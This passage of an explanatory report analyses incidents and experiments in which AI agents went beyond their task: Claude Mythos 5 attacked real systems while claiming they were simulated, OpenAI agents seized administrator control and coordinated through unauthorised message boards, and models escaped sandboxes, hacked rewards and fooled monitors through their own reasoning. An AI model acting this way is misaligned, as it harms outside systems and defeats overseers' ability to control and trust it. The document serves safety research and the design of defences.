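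Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. Counting actions instead gives 17 in 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 2 in 35 for Sol, a rate about seven times as high for Mythos 5. Counting runs is better because the actions came in clusters. One decision to attack a project can easily produce several actions, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the agents in six of the nine Mythos 5 runs were only following such messages, three of the 43 runs (7%) would involve an independent decision to overstep, which is hard to distinguish from Sol's one in 35.

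Faulty prompts also complicate the comparison. In some runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed, so the prompts explain only part of the behaviour.

Hacking skill seems unlikely to explain Mythos 5's record. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests, and Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in AISI's July study.

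### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic at first said Claude had attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were simulated. In September the company withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. By then it had read the models' reasoning more thoroughly, examined their internal activity and run resampling experiments. In resampling, researchers return to a point in a recorded run, change what the model sees there, and let the model continue from that point many times.

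Belief in the simulation does not seem to have driven Mythos 5's attack. Researchers replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its surroundings might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

Only unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never used that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

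The model also read the evidence selectively. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure had fallen close to zero long before the model published the package. When the model acknowledged some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually didn't reconsider the plan. It switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

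The model seems to have kept going because of its own recent activity. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in 40% when three more turns followed the reminder.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already accepted that its target was real, and further proof barely changed how often it engaged with the target, from 69% of replays to 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A one-line statement of scope had a similarly large effect in AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra.

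These experiments don't prove that Mythos 5 privately knew the truth. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found hints of unspoken doubt, such as a signal meaning "this is real" in 19% of the actions where the model referred to a simulation. Anthropic treats these readings as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions. Each replay also began from a transcript full of the model's earlier decisions, which may have made the model more likely to continue.

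Whether or not it was sincere, the simulation claim made Mythos 5's actions less likely to be flagged. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of them when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This gives some support to AISI's warning that misbehaviour by stronger models may be harder to catch, although the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote down the harm it had done.

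### Eight models in the same scenarios

Anthropic's simulations are better evidence about scaling than the incidents, because every model faced the same scenarios. In one, the model could solve a hacking task only by going outside the permitted scope. A separate model, acting as an automated auditor, simulated the surrounding internet and the people on it. A run counted as severely harmful if the tested model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious code, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system.

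A second scenario used ordinary software and data work that the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The results, from the oldest models to the newest, were:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
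| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs of the hacking task, the fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance. It matters for the scaling question only if the later model is at least as capable, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 allows a check:

| Measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
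|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Built a full working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |

The index scores have wide, overlapping error bars, so the three models are best treated as roughly equal in general ability. They are also about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 is the best at building exploits and Opus 5 is far behind. Lack of skill therefore can't explain why Mythos 5.1 did less harm than Mythos 5. The two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, took harmful actions at almost the same rate, even though their scores on the Firefox test of hacking skill differ by 46 points.

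This is one of the clearest cases of a later model being much less willing to overstep than an earlier one, despite being at least as capable. It also undermines any simple rule that models better at hacking overstep more, at least where overstepping takes little skill.

The longer trend is less reassuring because Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6, by 12 points with a margin of error of about 10. The rate seems to have peaked sharply with Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 then had the lowest rate of the eight models, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still had higher rates than some older, weaker models. Part of the remaining difference could be skill, if the older models were sometimes willing to take harmful actions but failed to carry them out.

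The decline is clearer in the sandbox scenario, from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 than for Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox.

The rank correlation between the models' results in the two scenarios is exactly 0, so a model's rank in one doesn't predict its rank in the other. Willingness evidently depends a good deal on the situation.

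Replays of the real incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic started each model just before the harmful step and recorded whether it held back on its next turn. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript and almost never in the research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back roughly 75% to 85% of the time in all three. A developer who tested Opus 5 on only one of these transcripts could have judged it very safe or very unsafe, depending on the transcript.

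In a third scenario, Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that the result would depend on willingness. None of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so the extra training must have made the difference. Anthropic also reviewed its training and found evidence that training was part of the reason Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors.

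### Why the lower rates may mislead

In the simulated hacking task, every model that did severe harm had first concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after saying that they were in a simulation, which was correct in this task.

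The harm rate therefore combines two quantities:

harm rate = chance of concluding it is fake × chance of doing harm after concluding this

To illustrate with invented numbers, a model at 90% on both quantities would do harm in 81% of runs, and a model at 60% and 50% would do harm in 30%. Anthropic found that the newer models were lower on both. But the first quantity depends on how convincing the auditor's simulation was, and a real system gives different clues, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower than 30%. The second quantity is more worrying because the incidents show that a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation.

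A model that suspects it is being tested could also appear better behaved than it is. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less in peralice's small experiment when told that its task was part of a benchmark. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, after analysing AISI's incident, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

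The auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic also has reservations about the exact ranking of the models. It built the hacking scenario around behaviour that had already appeared in Mythos 5, which would tend to make that model look worse than the others, though AISI's incident is separate evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual.

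Anthropic scored its models from 1 to 10 on biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this trait closely when it trained those two models, so the improvement probably came from broader changes rather than a targeted fix. But Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and did far less harm in the hacking task, so biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

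Anthropic ran and graded most of these experiments itself, often using Claude models as graders. It has given METR wide access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from it.

Anthropic's system card describes a test by another outside partner in which the model, tested as Fable 5.1, worked inside a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, a result that Anthropic's sandbox scenario didn't predict. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Opus 5 took the test only after the partner had fixed the flaw, so its clean record doesn't show whether it would have exploited the flaw.

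Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model changed nothing outside the test and didn't hide what it had done. The model used the extra information to complete its task, which is close to ordinary reward hacking. The incident is compatible with Mythos 5.1's 0% score in the sandbox scenario, because a test of 150 runs has about a 93% chance of missing a behavior that occurs once in 2,000 runs.

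## What the trend predicts for future training environments

Exploiting a flaw in a test distorts one measurement, but exploiting one during reinforcement learning (RL) also earns the agent a reward, which makes it more likely to use the exploit again. Flaws in a training environment can therefore affect how a model behaves long after training ends.

### How RL strengthens an exploit

In RL, a model attempts each task many times. Suppose a share q of attempts use an exploit that always earns full reward, while the rest are honest and succeed with probability s. If training simply weights each attempt by its reward, every round multiplies the odds of using the exploit by 1/s:

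q′ / (1 − q′) = (1/s) × q / (1 − q)

If honest work succeeds half the time, the odds that an attempt uses the exploit double each round, and an exploit that starts in one attempt in 1,000 reaches half of all attempts after about 10 rounds. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the same growth takes about 66 rounds. On an impossible task, only the exploit earns reward. Real training moves in smaller, noisier steps, so these round counts aren't forecasts, but exploits should spread fastest where honest work often fails.

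Habits that the reward doesn't target can spread in a similar way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. For example, a habit of searching the computer for useful files could become more common simply because it tends to appear in high-scoring attempts.

Which exploits pay off depends on the environment. Alibaba's Qwen team measured this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The table gives the share of its agent's training runs that showed each behaviour, and how often those runs passed:

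| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitted the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampered with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved a file containing the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampered with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Whether training strengthens an exploit depends on how well it does compared with other attempts at the same task. These averages are taken across different tasks, so although they suggest that training would strengthen retrieval and weaken tampering, they can't establish it. Agents often tamper when they are stuck, so the runs with tampering might have failed anyway.

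### What happened in real training runs

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence that exploitation can grow during training. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it reviewed the training records of the models involved and found that cheating had risen over those runs. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in version history.

One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the area where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that had no setting for the time. It gave itself administrator control of the computer, changed the time and earned its reward. This kind of probing of infrastructure beyond the task increased over the part of one training run that OpenAI charted.

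OpenAI also looked for agents communicating without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Its research model was in training while agents used the first improvised message board. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of such channels and probably made the idea more obvious to the agents that built a new board in July.

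These results come from a model that OpenAI already knew had misbehaved, so they may not be typical of its training runs. But they show that an increase can happen at a developer that looks for reward hacking and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new exploits in a much smaller model, trained with RL on real software bugs. The Qwen team removed the known routes to each project's later fixes, but as the model became more capable, its agents found other routes, such as reconnecting their copy of the project to its online source. Agents needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team kept it available but blocked commands that combined a project's web address with a download tool, and told the agent why. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively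 eliminated the hacking.

The rule worked because the team knew what to block. By June, the team had warned in *The Verification Horizon* that as agents improve, they may keep finding shortcuts that are hard to anticipate.

A controlled experiment supports the basic mechanism. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models with RL in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its reward and one that let it grade itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

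### From single exploits to seeking reward

A model could learn each exploit separately, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. The second, called reward-seeking, is more worrying because it can carry over to environments the model has never seen.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by training models on invented documents. The researchers used these documents to teach each model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then watched which it followed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that a model taught only that its grader prefers a certain coding style might adopt that style because it assumes the user wants it too.

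Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo concludes that RL can produce models willing to act against their developers' intentions when they believe it will earn more reward. Leaving out safety training makes the cause easier to identify, but it also makes the result a poor guide to how strongly a released model would behave this way.

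OpenAI reports a related change in its models' reasoning. By the end of RL aimed at raising capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Some of this reasoning was wrong. For example, a model could recognise that it was being tested on whether it would refuse dangerous instructions and still conclude that following them would earn the reward.

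For a fixed amount of computation, more varied RL training may favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts this effect and sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during RL. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

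Training on more varied environments favors working out what the grader rewards over learning shortcuts that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer spreads a million training attempts evenly over 100 environments. A shortcut that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 10,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, that limit falls to 100. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all million attempts in both cases. Honest problem-solving also works across environments, so variety doesn't necessarily favor reward-seeking over it.

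Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a habit that Claude Mythos Preview learned in some training environments and carried into other tasks. During training, Anthropic noticed the model leaving notes for "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version of the model that hadn't learned these habits.

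### Anthropic's review of its training

Anthropic later looked for the origins of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems. It searched training records for cases in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. Anthropic found no general increase during RL:

| Model | Early in RL | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
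| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Biased reasoning overlaps with reward hacking. In the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the most common form of biased reasoning was deciding that the tests wouldn't check something (42%). Guessing what the answer key said accounted for another 16%, and finding a loophole in the rules for 13%.

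Opus 5's average bias score in Anthropic's simulated scenarios, on a scale of 1 to 10, improved from about 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 late in RL. Anthropic thinks alignment environments may explain some of the improvement in its recent models. In one kind of alignment environment, Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

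Anthropic tested such environments on Mythos 5 but left them out of the released version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls that decision a mistake. A version partway through RL averaged 5.2 on the bias scale. Further training with more alignment environments lowered its score to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. The released model's training also penalised unnecessary questions, so the environments may not account for the whole difference.

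Anthropic's flat rates are compatible with OpenAI's rising ones because the two companies measured different behaviours in different models, and Anthropic had been removing hackable environments throughout this period. Anthropic's classifier also depends on what the model writes, so a model that hid its excuses would look less biased. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Nothing published links that accident to the figures in the table.

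### A prediction for tasks that keep up with the model

These findings suggest a prediction, which is reasoned from the exploit-rate formula rather than measured. On a fixed benchmark, a stronger model gets stuck less often, which can lower its exploit rate. Training tasks change, however, because a model learns nothing from the scores on a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. For pass-or-fail tasks with success rate s, the variance in scores is s(1 − s), which is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. The Qwen team, for instance, removed very easy tasks and unreliable failures from the training set for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

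Suppose a developer keeps replacing tasks so that the model always solves half of them honestly. In the opening example, the weak model found an exploit in 10% of the cases where it was stuck, the strong model found one in 60%, and both used half of the exploits they found. Their exploit rates would be:

| | Fixed benchmark | Training tasks with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 3.5% | 2.5% |
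| Strong model | 3% | 15% |

The exploit rate falls slightly on the benchmark and rises sixfold in training. If every exploit passes, exploits would also supply a growing share of the reward, making up about 5% of the weak model's successes and 23% of the strong model's.

The strong model's figure could easily be higher, because developers usually see only the pass rate, which counts exploits as well as honest successes. If a developer chose tasks with an overall pass rate of 50%, the strong model would solve only about 29% honestly and exploit another 21%, so more than two-fifths of its passes would be exploits.

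Selecting tasks by pass rate can also admit broken tasks. The weak model would pass an impossible task only 5% of the time, so the developer might discard it as too hard. The strong model would pass it 30% of the time by exploiting it, so the task would look useful for training. All the reward from that task would reinforce exploitation.

The prediction would fail if models became sufficiently less willing to use the exploits they find, or if developers removed flaws faster than models learn to find them. To cancel a sixfold rise in its chance of finding an exploit, the strong model would have to use only about 8% of the exploits it finds instead of 50%. If developers instead removed enough flaws to bring its chance of finding one back to 10%, its exploit rate would return to 2.5%. Cutting both the chance of finding an exploit and the share of found exploits it uses to about 40% of their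 values would also be enough.

### Why exploitation might decline

Willingness has already fallen by this much in some tests. Sol attacked decoy targets in about half its runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated hacking runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That fall alone would offset a rise of about two and a half times in the ability to find exploits, but not the sixfold rise in the example.

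Developers can also use RL feedback to their advantage, as Anthropic does when it rewards a model for accepting failure on an impossible task. This doesn't require the model to get worse at finding flaws.

Blocking an exploit during training may keep a model from learning to use it well. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to retrieve published fixes during training but received a warning each time. When the researchers removed the block for a test, the agent's performance fell slightly. They think the agent had never learned to use the retrieved material effectively. A stronger model might not need the practice, so this protection could weaken as models improve.

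Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce exploits in training, even if they care little about safety. In the Qwen team's experiments on three versions of SWE-bench, better task filtering and monitoring cut the rate of hacked successes from 28.6% to 0.6%, while legitimate successes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Training that rewards fewer exploits can evidently produce a model that is better at programming.

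### Why exploitation might grow

The number of training environments may grow faster than developers' capacity to check them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even afterward, staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

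Anthropic warned in its August post, and again in September, that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance. A developer can use a strong model to check environments for a weaker one, but the developer's best model may find flaws that no available reviewer would notice. Reviewers can have other advantages, such as more time or access to the grader's code or the correct answer, but they must find the flaws across a very large number of environments.

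Monitoring can also leave behind the exploits that are hardest to detect. Suppose 90 of 100 exploits are obvious and 10 are subtle, and a monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. If caught exploits earn no reward, 12.5 are still rewarded on average, and 8 of those are subtle. The monitor cuts rewarded exploits by almost nine-tenths, but the subtle share rises from 10% to 64%. Training would then reinforce mainly the kind of exploit the monitor misses, even as the detected cheating rate falls.

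Flaws in training environments can affect a model's behavior outside those environments. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be hackable. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The training run shows that this can happen, but because it concentrated so many bad environments, it gives little evidence of how much harm a few missed flaws would do.

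A newer version can also be worse. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Neither problem necessarily means more reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Developers can evidently recover from a bad version, but they can't assume that each release will improve on the last.

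The 2026 evidence suggests improvement on exploits that developers know about and can test for. Evidence of improvement is much weaker for exploits they haven't recognised, which are the new ones a more capable model is most likely to find.

### Checking that tasks are solvable

A developer that wants to avoid rewarding exploits should first make sure that honest work can succeed. A basic check is to run the grader on the original faulty program, which should fail, and on a known correct solution, which should pass. The Qwen team does this for its software tasks, but the check isn't sufficient. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake.

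The team therefore had an AI judge explore each task and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. It compared the judge with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The judge scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched. It scored highest on matching when it was shown the correct solution. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be low quality, so a developer shouldn't assume that an unsolved task is merely difficult.

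Checks made before training can miss tasks that become impossible later, for example because a download fails or a tool stops working. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task stays solvable throughout a large training run. Developers could discard the individual attempts affected by such faults.

### Keeping answers out of reach

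Telling agents not to retrieve the answer doesn't reliably stop them if it is still available. *AuraForge* (2026) tested 26 combinations of agent software and model on security-related coding tasks, where agents could access the project's history and the internet. The instructions prohibited retrieving the reference solution, but agents did so in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Some agents found a copy of the project inside the software running them. The researchers then removed the history entirely and blocked access to the internet and to software downloads while agents worked.

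Answers can be left in many places in a training environment. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on several kinds of task together, reports that the model copied existing code during training. The team removed leftover build files, installed copies of the project, duplicate source folders, and later fixes in the version history. They also restored the protected test files before scoring, so an agent couldn't gain by changing them.

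Isolation also has to cover the services that environments share, such as the package server in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Isolating an environment this strictly would make some training less realistic, since real programmers download packages and read documentation. A developer could supply approved copies of both, but would have to maintain them.

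Isolation does not remove an agent's inclination to look for exploits. In *Coding or Cheating?*, agents kept searching for fixes even when none were available. But isolation prevents these searches from earning reward, so training should at least not make them more common.

### Graders that change with the model

The Qwen team wants a grader to be usable at scale, faithful to what the user wants and hard to fool, and argues that existing graders usually meet only two of these criteria. Automated tests scale well and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what a user wants. AI judges also scale well and can assess more, but a stronger model may learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them to score a large training run.

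The team's experiments show that its models exploited particular weaknesses and that repairs helped. The team also concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. This conclusion goes further than the experiments support, because a few successful repairs can't establish that new ones will always be needed.

For software tasks, the team combined tests with a monitor that examines how the agent reached its solution. Unlike a test of the finished program, the monitor can catch an agent that copied a correct fix. The team's record of each run includes the commands, file inspections, network use and edits, so a monitor can judge the agent's actions without penalising what the agent writes in its chain of thought. An agent could still learn to make its actions look innocent, so developers would need to check a sample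 of the runs that the monitor passes.

Better grading can make a model look worse at first. If the Qwen team's rates for hacked and honest successes are both shares of all runs, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1% while honest successes rose by 20 percentage points. A developer choosing between the two training methods by pass rate alone would have picked the one that produced more cheating.
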